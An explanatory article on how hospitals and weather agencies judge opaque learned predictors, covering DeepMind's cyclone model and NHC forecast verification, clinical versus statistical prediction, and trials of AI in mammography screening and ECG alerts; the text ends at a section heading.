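# Overseeing learned predictors that clinicians and weather forecasters cannot inspect

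## What these predictors are and why their users cannot inspect them

A learned predictor is a computer model that derives its predictions from patterns in past data rather than from rules or equations that people wrote. Hospitals use such models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, deteriorate or die. Weather agencies use them to forecast rain, temperature and storm paths. Some of these models now predict at least as well as the experts who consult them, but a doctor or forecaster usually cannot trace why a model gave a particular prediction. Such a model is opaque, even if its code is public. Overseeing it means deciding, without being able to follow its workings, when to rely on it, overrule it or switch it off.

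Predictions can be harder to check in medicine than in weather forecasting. A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, and forecasters issue a new one every six hours while the storm lasts. A prediction that a patient will die within five years can take five years to check. If a doctor acts on it and the patient lives, nobody can say for certain whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

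### From past cases to a prediction

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a patient's risk of lung cancer from a chest X-ray. The developer collects many old X-rays and a record of which patients turned out to have the disease. A computer stores each image as a grid of pixel brightness values. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called parameters, turns that grid into one number between 0 and 1. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program compares each output with what happened to the patient, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Nobody tells the program what a tumour looks like. After many rounds the developer freezes the parameters, and the network can then produce a risk from a new patient's image. A model that uses patient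 records works the same way, with ages, blood values and past diagnoses in place of pixels.

An AI weather model is a learned predictor that forecasts the weather from the current state of the atmosphere. Its output has the same form as its input, so it can run on its own results. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind the recent models of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment as 84 numbers (six quantities at each of 13 heights, plus six at the surface) for each of roughly a million points on a global grid. It takes two such states, six hours apart, and returns the state six hours after the second. That result becomes part of the next input, and repeating the process sixty times produces a fifteen-day forecast.

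The developers trained the network first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and then on a smaller archive of the states from which ECMWF has started its real forecasts since 2016. For most of the training, they corrected the network after each forecast step. In the final stages, they let it run on its own output for up to eight steps and corrected it for the accumulated error.

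Observations of the atmosphere are incomplete, and small differences grow, so a single forecast hides how uncertain the future is. Forecasters therefore want an ensemble: many forecasts for the same case, varied to show the range of likely outcomes. Alet and colleagues get the variation from two places. They feed 32 random numbers into the network at each step, and they train four separate networks, each with about 180 million parameters. The training score rewards an honest spread. For each quantity at each place, training draws two forecasts, *x₁* and *x₂*, and compares them with what happened, *y*:

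(|*x₁* − *y*| + |*x₂* − *y*|) / 2 − |*x₁* − *x₂*| / 2

The first part increases with the forecasts' distance from the truth. The second reduces the total when the two forecasts differ, so a network that always returned one confident answer would get no reduction when it was wrong. Over many cases, the average total is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

For tropical cyclones, DeepMind added a second kind of training data from IBTrACS, a historical database of nearly 5,000 storms. At each grid point, the cyclone version also gives the chance that a storm's centre lies nearby and how strong the storm would be if it did. The model calculates these storm figures from the large-scale weather and does not feed them back into the next step.

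### What the equations give a forecaster

A physics-based model forecasts the weather by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture on a supercomputer, and finer detail takes more computation. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, so computing them from equations requires a grid fine enough to resolve the ring. The *Peer Review File* (2026) for DeepMind's cyclone article in *Nature* lists grid spacings of 9 km for ECMWF's global ensemble and 2 km for the storm-following innermost grid of HAFS, the American hurricane model. To use fine grids, agencies cover a smaller area or run fewer forecasts. A trained network produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on a single specialised chip, according to Alet and colleagues.

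The AI weather model still depends on physics-based systems. ECMWF's system helped produce the reconstruction of past weather on which the network trained, and the same kind of system merges new observations into the starting state for each forecast. Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), makes the point about training in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The AI model can inherit errors from this data. The abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, which presents DeepMind's next model, lists inherited bias as a shortcoming of earlier AI models, and the new model adds recent satellite data to the starting state. Because an AI model and a physics-based model can share errors, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

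No forecaster follows the billions of operations inside a physics-based model either, but the equations give its parts a meaning. If the model weakens a storm, the forecaster can look at the wind shear (the change of wind with height, which tends to tear storms apart), run the model again with less shear, and compare the result with what theory predicts. A forecaster can also look at the shear in an AI weather model's output, but no written equation connects it to the storm strength the model predicts.

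### Secrecy, scale and missing theory

People mean different things when they call a model a black box, and the remedies differ. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by the public's lack of technical training, and by machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Hospitals and weather agencies can hire people with technical training, so for them it is more useful to drop the second cause and split the third in two, which leaves secrecy, scale and missing theory.

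The simplest reason users cannot inspect a predictor is secrecy. A vendor sells a risk score but keeps the model to itself, so the hospital cannot see which inputs affect the score or by how much. A contract or a law can end this secrecy. DeepMind's cyclone model was also kept secret for a time. An anonymous referee noted in the *Peer Review File* that the code supplied for review lacked the network's architecture and parameters, and the authors promised to release both on acceptance.

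Even when the vendor publishes everything, the predictor is still too large for a person to inspect by reading its parameters. Four networks with 180 million parameters each have 720 million in total, and reading one per second without stopping would take about 23 years. Reading them would also explain little, because a single parameter has no meaning apart from the others.

The lack of a theory explaining why a predictor works is a separate problem, and even a tiny model can have it. For example, a one-line rule might predict relapse from a blood marker nobody understands. The arithmetic is simple and the vendor hides nothing, but because no one knows why the marker is associated with relapse, no one can tell for which patients the association might fail.

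DeepMind's cyclone model is an unusually clear example of a predictor whose code is public but whose accuracy is still unexplained. DeepMind released the code and trained parameters on 6 August 2026, and Google now offers the code under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The model had gained about a day of lead time over earlier ones. Researchers had regarded fine resolution as the main route to accurate forecasts of storm strength, but Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which announced the release, describes a grid of 28 km and reports that a smaller version on a 111 km grid also did well. The company wrote that how the models manage this "remains an open research question" and invited other researchers to help answer it.

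Despite that admission, the authors offer a partial explanation of where the model's information comes from. In the *Peer Review File* they accept a referee's objection that the model does not resolve the storm's core and only infers its strength from the surrounding atmosphere. Surface winds on a coarse grid are too weak, they argue, but the network can draw on all the other atmospheric quantities together. This fits what meteorologists already know. The warmth of the sea and the temperature of the air above it limit a storm's strength, wind shear keeps many storms below that limit, and much of this is visible on a coarse grid. An experiment by the authors also supports this explanation, since their model, trained on both weather maps and the storm database, had substantially smaller errors than an approach that left out the database and took storm strength from the forecast maps.

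The source of the signal is roughly clear, and so is the part of training that brings it out. But nobody has explained how the network combines these quantities into a wind speed for one storm, or why the result competes with models that compute the core at 2 km. A coarse grid is no advantage in general. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models have persistently underestimated storm strength. The lack of an explanation matters most to a supervisor when the weather is unfamiliar, because a theory of why the pattern holds would also indicate when it should stop holding.

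Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that nobody knows why AI forecasting models get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says that he, at least, does not know the reason, and that not knowing makes forecasters uncomfortable.

### Reading the record

A supervisor who cannot inspect a predictor's workings can still compare its predictions with outcomes. Medicine and weather forecasting have several measures for this, each of which assesses a different aspect of the predictions. In the invented table below, a model has sorted 1,000 patients into three groups by the risk of an illness it predicted for them.

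| Stated risk | Patients | Fell ill | Stayed well | Share who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 | 1% |
| 4% | 300 | 12 | 288 | 4% |
| 50% | 100 | 32 | 68 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

If the hospital flags only the 100 patients in the 50% group, sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, is 32 of 50, or 64%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 32 of 100, or 32%. If the hospital flags the 4% group as well, sensitivity rises to 44 of 50, or 88%, while positive predictive value drops to 44 of 400, or 11%. Lowering the threshold this way gives nurses four times as many alarms to answer, although the model has not changed.

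The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random affected person above a random unaffected one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one affected and one unaffected person. The affected person ranks higher in the equivalent of 39,950 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.84.

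Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. It is perfect in the two lower groups of the table and poor in the top group, where the predicted risk was 50% but only 32% fell ill. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people by risk. If the model had predicted 90% for the top group, the AUC would be the same, but the prediction would have badly misled a doctor considering a dangerous operation.

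Weather forecasters use the same ideas under other names. They call sensitivity "probability of detection" and positive predictive value "success rate", as an anonymous referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* when DeepMind's paper called them "recall" and "precision". If 300 members of a 1,000-member ensemble show rapid intensification (a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours), the forecast probability is 30%. In a calibrated system, rapid intensification should follow about 30% of such forecasts. For quantities such as wind speed, forecasters also use skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. An error of 12 knots against a baseline error of 20 is a skill of 40%.

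An ensemble can come from a single model, but a consensus forecast combines the forecasts of several models in a plain or weighted average. It often does well because the models' errors partly cancel. The NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026, according to Brown in The Straits Times. Its human specialists then weigh all this guidance and issue the official forecast. An opaque model in the average influences every forecaster who uses that average, even one who never looks at the model's own output.

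### When the supervisor predicts worse than the model

A senior doctor can check a junior colleague's diagnosis by examining the patient again, provided the senior doctor is the better diagnostician. The central problem of overseeing these predictors is that a supervisor who predicts worse than the model cannot check it by redoing its work.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and the model is right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80. A doctor who overruled the model at every disagreement would therefore correct 80 errors and introduce 180. The disagreements still help the doctor choose which cases to examine more closely, because they contain 80 of the model's 100 errors in about a quarter of the cases, but they don't show who is right. In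 the other 20 errors the doctor is wrong as well, so there is no disagreement to flag them. The number of shared errors rises if the same blurred image misleads both.

Formulas were outperforming experts long before the formulas became unreadable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes a clinical method, in which a person weighs the data informally and perhaps discusses the case with colleagues, from a mechanical method, in which an explicit procedure such as an equation combines the data. The psychologist Paul Meehl had compared the two in a 1954 book. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a forensic science review, he examined twenty studies, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and found that statistical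 methods consistently outperformed skilled people. Clinical psychologists received the book with hostility.

Larger reviews have mostly supported Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical prediction equalled or beat clinical prediction across many tasks, regardless of the judges' experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. A summary in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

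The margin is smaller than that count suggests, because many of the comparisons are close to even. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistics. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites an average advantage of 0.12 standard deviations across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. In some tasks, people tend to err in a known direction. Doctors tend to overestimate how long palliative cancer patients will live, according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*, and researchers have built scores and learned predictors in response.

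This literature applies only in part to today's predictors. Meehl based his case on formulas that had the same cues as the human judges, so it doesn't show what a doctor adds by noticing something the formula never received. Several scholars concluded from the findings that people should choose the variables, which they do well, and leave the combining, which they do poorly, to a formula. Because the older formulas were short, a clinician working this way could read every variable and object to one that made no sense. A network that takes in a raw X-ray learns its own cues during training, so the clinician no longer chooses the variables or combines them.

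### Who does the overseeing

Doctors and forecasters see a predictor's output one case at a time, and they often have evidence the model lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or fresh measurements from an aircraft inside the storm. One case is little evidence of whether a stated risk of 30% was sound. The hospital or weather agency can judge that over hundreds of cases if it keeps the predictions and outcomes together. It also chooses the model and sets the threshold. Developers can retrain the model and run experiments on it, as DeepMind did when it tested the value of the storm database. Regulators decide what evidence a developer must show before selling certain medical products, and they depend heavily on what the other parties record and disclose.

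These roles overlap. NHC forecasters worked with DeepMind on the *Nature* article, and the NHC sends the company regular feedback and has an agreement with Google to help develop the models. This gives DeepMind criticism from people who know hurricanes and gives the NHC early access to the workings of a model it relies on. Every six hours during a storm, the NHC also has to judge how much weight to give that model.

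## Measuring a predictor against the experts it is said to beat

The NHC can base that judgement on a yearly record of forecast errors, including its own. After each season, its staff compare the official forecasts and the main models' forecasts with what the storms did. Such comparisons take more work in medicine, and one common study design makes models look better than they would be in a clinic.

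### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its model finds cancer on scans better than radiologists do. The hospital would want to know a few things about the test behind that claim:

- Did the model and the radiologists read the same scans? If the model skipped the blurred ones, its average would improve without any merit of its own.
- Did the model use only what a doctor would have had at the time? Old hospital records also contain later test results and treatments, and a model that draws on them is partly reading the answer.
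- How well would a crude method have done? Where 99% of people are healthy, calling everyone healthy is right 99% of the time.
- Who were the experts? One radiologist, two radiologists who settle their disagreements, and a radiologist who has already seen the model's output are different opponents.

Whether a predictor beats the experts can depend on whether it is compared with one expert or with several working together. The Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covered 257,671 screening mammograms (breast X-rays) from 2014 to 2018. Two radiologists read each one, and arbitration settled their disagreements. The first radiologist alone found 63.7% of the cancers, while the full procedure found 73.9% with almost the same rate of false alarms. A model that found 70%, with no more false alarms, would do better than the first radiologist alone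 but worse than the full procedure.

### How the NHC keeps score

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the NHC's procedure and give its results for 2025. In each official forecast, forecasters predict a storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind) at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the NHC compares each forecast with its "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of where the storm was and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions, and the intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and reconstructed wind speeds.

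Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the NHC also converts errors into skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and how past storms moved. It uses no information about the present state of the atmosphere. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, is the baseline for intensity forecasts.

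At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the average track error was 191.0 nautical miles for the baseline, 49.2 for the official forecast and 41.4 for the mean of DeepMind's ensemble. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.) This gives:

official forecast: 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74.2%

DeepMind: 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0 = 78.3%

DeepMind's model leads by about four points of skill. The same results also show that its error was 16%, or 14 km, smaller than the official one. All three figures are correct, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a percentage in a headline.

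Forecasters' skill can hold steady while their errors grow. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour intensity error was 13.7 knots, up from an average of 10.0 over the previous five years. But the storms were harder to forecast. Three reached Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, and the baseline error rose from 16.5 to 23.1 knots. Skill therefore rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

Critics have objected that these baselines measure difficulty poorly, and some have proposed a consensus forecast as the baseline instead. Cangialosi and colleagues answer with an unpublished NHC study of 1990 to 2009, in which baseline errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours. They conclude that the baselines are suitable, if imperfect, over a season and less useful for a single storm. When two forecasts cover the same cases, though,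 the choice of baseline can't change which one scores better, only how large the margin looks.

The NHC is careful to compare forecasts on identical cases, and the 2025 figures show why. DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two Atlantic storms. Over the whole season, the official 48-hour track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles in 148 cases. In the 135 cases for which every model had a forecast, it averaged 49.2, so the other 13 must have averaged about 97. Comparing DeepMind's error of 41.4 with the full-season 53.4 instead of 49.2 would have overstated the model's lead by about half.

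A fair comparison must also account for when each forecast becomes available. For the forecast cycle that begins at 12:00 UTC, the NHC publishes at 15:00, but the American global model, GFS, does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The NHC therefore takes the 06:00 run, shifts it to fit the storm's observed position and intensity at 12:00, and scores that version. This measures how much the model could help a forecaster at the deadline, which isn't quite the same as how good the model is. The NHC also counts a case only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast, so these averages don't penalize a model for predicting that a storm will last longer than it does.

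### Where DeepMind's model won in 2025

The table gives the average errors from Cangialosi and colleagues, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's ensemble mean second.

| Official / DeepMind | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
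| Atlantic intensity (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 11.5 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.5 / 15.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks better than the official forecast did from 12 to 72 hours ahead, by 18% at 72 hours. The two were nearly equal at 96 hours, and the official forecast was slightly better at 120. In the eastern Pacific, the model had no advantage on the first day but was clearly better from 48 to 120 hours, with 27% less error at 96 hours. The official forecasts there set accuracy records that season at every lead time from 24 hours on.

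For intensity, however, the model and the forecasters were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, with the model slightly better at lead times between 36 and 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time.

It is hard to know how much of this pattern would recur. At 120 hours, the Atlantic comparison uses 59 forecasts and the Pacific comparison uses 49. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, and only about eleven named Atlantic storms contributed, so these forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The published averages have no margins of error. The two-mile advantage at 96 hours in the Atlantic is probably noise. The advantage from 24 to 72 hours is more convincing because it is larger and persists across neighbouring lead times.

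This gives the NHC good reason to weight the model heavily when forecasting tracks in these two basins, but less reason to defer to it on intensity. A season's average also doesn't show how well the model predicts record-breaking weather.

The results don't transfer to other AI weather models either. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), Michael Lowry reports that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model did about as well as DeepMind's on tracks but worse than the simple baseline on intensity. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the model's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

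### Forecasters who had seen the model

The forecasters who produce the official forecast in these comparisons use AI themselves. According to Brown in The Straits Times, the NHC began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters relied largely on DeepMind's model to predict that Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, would reach Category 5. Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 mph when they made the prediction.

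The forecasters could therefore read the model's forecast before giving their own, so the comparison measures whether their changes to it helped. On average, they would have done better by issuing the model's forecast unaltered for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead, but worse by doing so for eastern Pacific intensity. Nobody can tell from these figures how accurate the forecasters would have been without the model.

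The comparison also becomes less informative as forecasters rely on the model more. If they copied it every time, their errors would be identical to the model's, and comparing them would tell us nothing about human judgement. Forecasters came closer to doing this with Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, when, according to KSL, they shaped their forecasts from the start to match DeepMind's closely.

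Average error also doesn't measure consistency from one forecast to the next, which forecasters deliberately aim for. An official who has ordered an evacuation because of one forecast can't easily reverse it six hours later, so the NHC adjusts its forecasts gradually, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily, according to Local 10. But the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent from run to run for Isaias.

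### The one-day gain

The widely repeated claim that DeepMind's model gives an extra day of warning comes from the company's *Nature* article of August 2026. Google DeepMind says it tested the model against other leading weather models on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) puts the number of storms at more than two hundred worldwide. The company reports an average gain of more than 24 hours of lead time for track, intensity and wind extent, which means the model's three-day forecast was about as accurate as the two-day forecast of earlier models.

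This test compared DeepMind's model with other models, not human forecasters, and used storms that had already happened. In 2025, the model had to issue its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Its track error in the Atlantic that year was 66.5 nautical miles at 72 hours, while ECMWF's physics-based model had an error of 65.2 at 48 hours, so DeepMind's model again gained about a day. The official forecast from the NHC's forecasters had an error of 62.2 at 60 hours and 81.4 at 72. By interpolation, its error reached 66.5 at about 63 hours, so DeepMind's model gained roughly nine hours over the human forecasters.

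The results for intensity were mixed. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had a three-day error of 14.6 knots, smaller than the two-day error of either version of HAFS, the American hurricane model. In the eastern Pacific, one version of HAFS was the best intensity model at four and five days, with a five-day error of 12.0 knots compared with 16.7 for DeepMind's model.

The people who keep these records are not independent of the model. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the *Nature* article, as did Franklin, who compiled many of the figures for 2026. Their involvement would be more worrying in a study that depended on judgement. The errors are measured as distances and wind speeds, and the NHC chose its scoring method long before DeepMind had a model to enter. The best track involves some subjective smoothing, but every forecast is scored against the same track.

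### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind's model extended its lead in track forecasting in 2026. Local 10 reports that, in Franklin's figures up to 6 September, the model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days and was about level on intensity. Those figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the lead on tracks persisted in mid-October. The figures are preliminary.

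The best intensity guidance in Franklin's figures was HCCA, a consensus forecast that weights models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. CIRA (2026), an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, reported in April that it and the NHC were working to add DeepMind's forecasts to HCCA. If they finished before the season, HCCA's better results would be partly due to DeepMind's forecasts, so they may not count against DeepMind's model.

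The model became famous for its forecast of Isaias, which made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Three days earlier, the leading physics-based models had placed the landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi. According to Infobae, DeepMind says its model stayed within 60 km of the true location from three days out. Lowry reports that the weather company HurriLab found the ensembles of physics-based forecasts were also at least a day too late. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of the *Nature* article.

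One storm is weak evidence, even when the success is this striking. Brennan says that the official forecast of Isaias's intensity was 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, and that DeepMind's model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. The Atlantic added little other evidence that year, since Isaias was the only one of its ten named storms to become a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

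### Why old scans can flatter a model

A hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone forecasts, so the National Hurricane Center can score a dozen forecasts against one storm. Researchers can't score mammogram readings this way because the reading itself partly determines which cancers anyone learns about. A woman whose scan looks suspicious has further tests, while a woman with a clear result has none until her next screening or until she finds a lump.

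The quickest way to compare a model with radiologists is a retrospective reader study. Researchers collect old scans with known outcomes, ask radiologists to read them afresh, and run the model on the same scans. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review in which AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in such studies, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during real screening of consecutive women, the two performed about equally.

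The likely reason is that the study setting handicaps the radiologists but doesn't change the software's output. They know that no patient depends on their answer and that the sample probably contains far more cancers than they see at work, so they may set their threshold for suspicion differently. They may also lack the earlier scans and colleagues they would normally consult.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared a model with radiologists' original decisions on past screening examinations and found no advantage for the model. When the researchers set the model's threshold to match the first radiologist's rate of false alarms, the model found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%.

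A hospital that expected the positive predictive value from the Norwegian sample would overestimate how many of the women it flagged had cancer, even if sensitivity were the same in both places. The sample contained 1,254 cancers in 13,896 examinations, or 9%, whereas screening usually finds about six per 1,000 women. If a reader finds 68% of cancers and wrongly flags 2.4% of healthy women, about 74% of the flagged women in the Norwegian sample would have cancer, compared with about 15% in ordinary screening.

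Old scans also cannot show what a radiologist would do with the model's output. The sample included 305 interval cancers, which are found between two screenings, after radiologists have cleared the woman. The model gave its highest score, 10, to 122 of them. AI would not necessarily have caught those 122 cancers earlier, because the model also gave that score to about 9% of the women without cancer. No programme could recall every woman with a score of 10, and nobody knows whether a radiologist who saw that score would have picked out the right ones.

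Retrospective data can also understate a model's accuracy. If the model flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, and the cancer does not surface during follow-up, the study counts the flag as a false alarm. Only a study in which someone acts on the model's output can show whether such flags were correct.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of such a model took place in Sweden's national screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in the AI arm estimated the risk from each examination, sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and supported the radiologists' reading. About 90% of the examinations went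 to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Random assignment solves the problem of the missing outcomes without putting any woman through both procedures. The two groups differ at the start only by chance, so any later difference in their outcomes must come from the procedure or from chance.

The investigators planned three analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the first, a safety check on the initial 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), so the investigators claimed only that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

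The next analysis covered all 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives cancer detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), or roughly one additional cancer for every 700 women. False positives did not rise significantly, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

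Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one of these leads to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is not a strong sign, because a harmless cancer would often look the same.

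Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, are a better test because there should be fewer of them if AI support finds dangerous cancers earlier. The third analysis found 12% fewer in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysis was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The result is therefore reassuring evidence that replacing most second readings did not let more cancers through, but it does not establish that fewer women will have an interval cancer. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

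MASAI compared radiologists who had the software, usually working alone, with pairs who did not, so it did not test the software by itself against radiologists. It is strong evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers with much less labour in a programme like Sweden's that uses the same software and divides the work the same way. It is much weaker evidence for programmes that use other software or already have one radiologist read each scan. A predictor's performance can also drop sharply on new patients, as outside researchers found with the Epic Sepsis Model, an American hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection.

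ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, compared several ways of reading the same women's scans, much as the NHC scores several forecasts of the same storm. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the standard for non-inferiority. The comparison between AI alone and two radiologists is the closest to a direct test of model against experts, and the two performed about equally. In AI-STREAM, a prospective Korean study in which a single radiologist read each scan, cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support.

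*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM to get a ratio of 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advises readers not to use the average. The trials addressed different questions, so the average has no clear meaning.

Like MASAI, the non-randomised German study PRAIM found a higher cancer detection rate with AI. Among its 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a study this large, but the two groups of women, or the radiologists who read their scans, may have differed in other ways.

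### A trial that counted deaths

Some predictors are useful mainly because they do work that experts don't have time to do, rather than because they beat the experts. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and hospitals take so many that no specialist could study each one for subtle signs that a patient may soon die. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a network that estimates this risk. The trial took place in Taiwan and involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. In the intervention group, physicians received the network's report and a warning when it rated a patient's risk as high, while in the control group they received neither.

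Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, against 4.3% in the control group, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups over time, was 0.83. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The benefit was concentrated among patients with a high-risk ECG, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. The hazard ratio for these patients was 0.69, and those in the intervention group received more intensive care.

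Deaths matter more than detected cancers, and here the investigators could count them after three months. But the trial tested the network together with the physicians' response to its warnings. On a ward with no free intensive care beds, the same warnings would be just as accurate but might not save anyone. The trial also doesn't show whether the network predicts risk better than a cardiologist, because it compared physicians with and without the warnings.

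## Testing a clinical predictor on local patients and looking for misleading cues

The trial in Taiwan measured how the ECG warnings affected patients at the participating hospitals. A hospital elsewhere that bought the same network would have different patients, different ECG machines and different practices for deciding who gets a recording, and any of these could change how well the network predicts. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data used to train a model and the cases it is later applied to. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the model on people or places that played no part in building it, but good results at some outside sites don't show how well the model will predict at another.

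A difference in routine between hospitals can cause a shift. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a blood value that rises in severe infection, only when a patient looks very ill. A model trained there may learn to treat having a lactate test as a bad sign, whatever its result. At a hospital that tests nearly everyone who arrives with a fever, the same model would raise many false alarms.

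The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied example. It comes with the patient-record software of Epic Systems, which had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't tell from another hospital's results how well the model will work on its own patients. TechTarget also describes a review that found only 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites, though the sepsis model alone runs in hundreds of hospitals.

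### How to run a silent test

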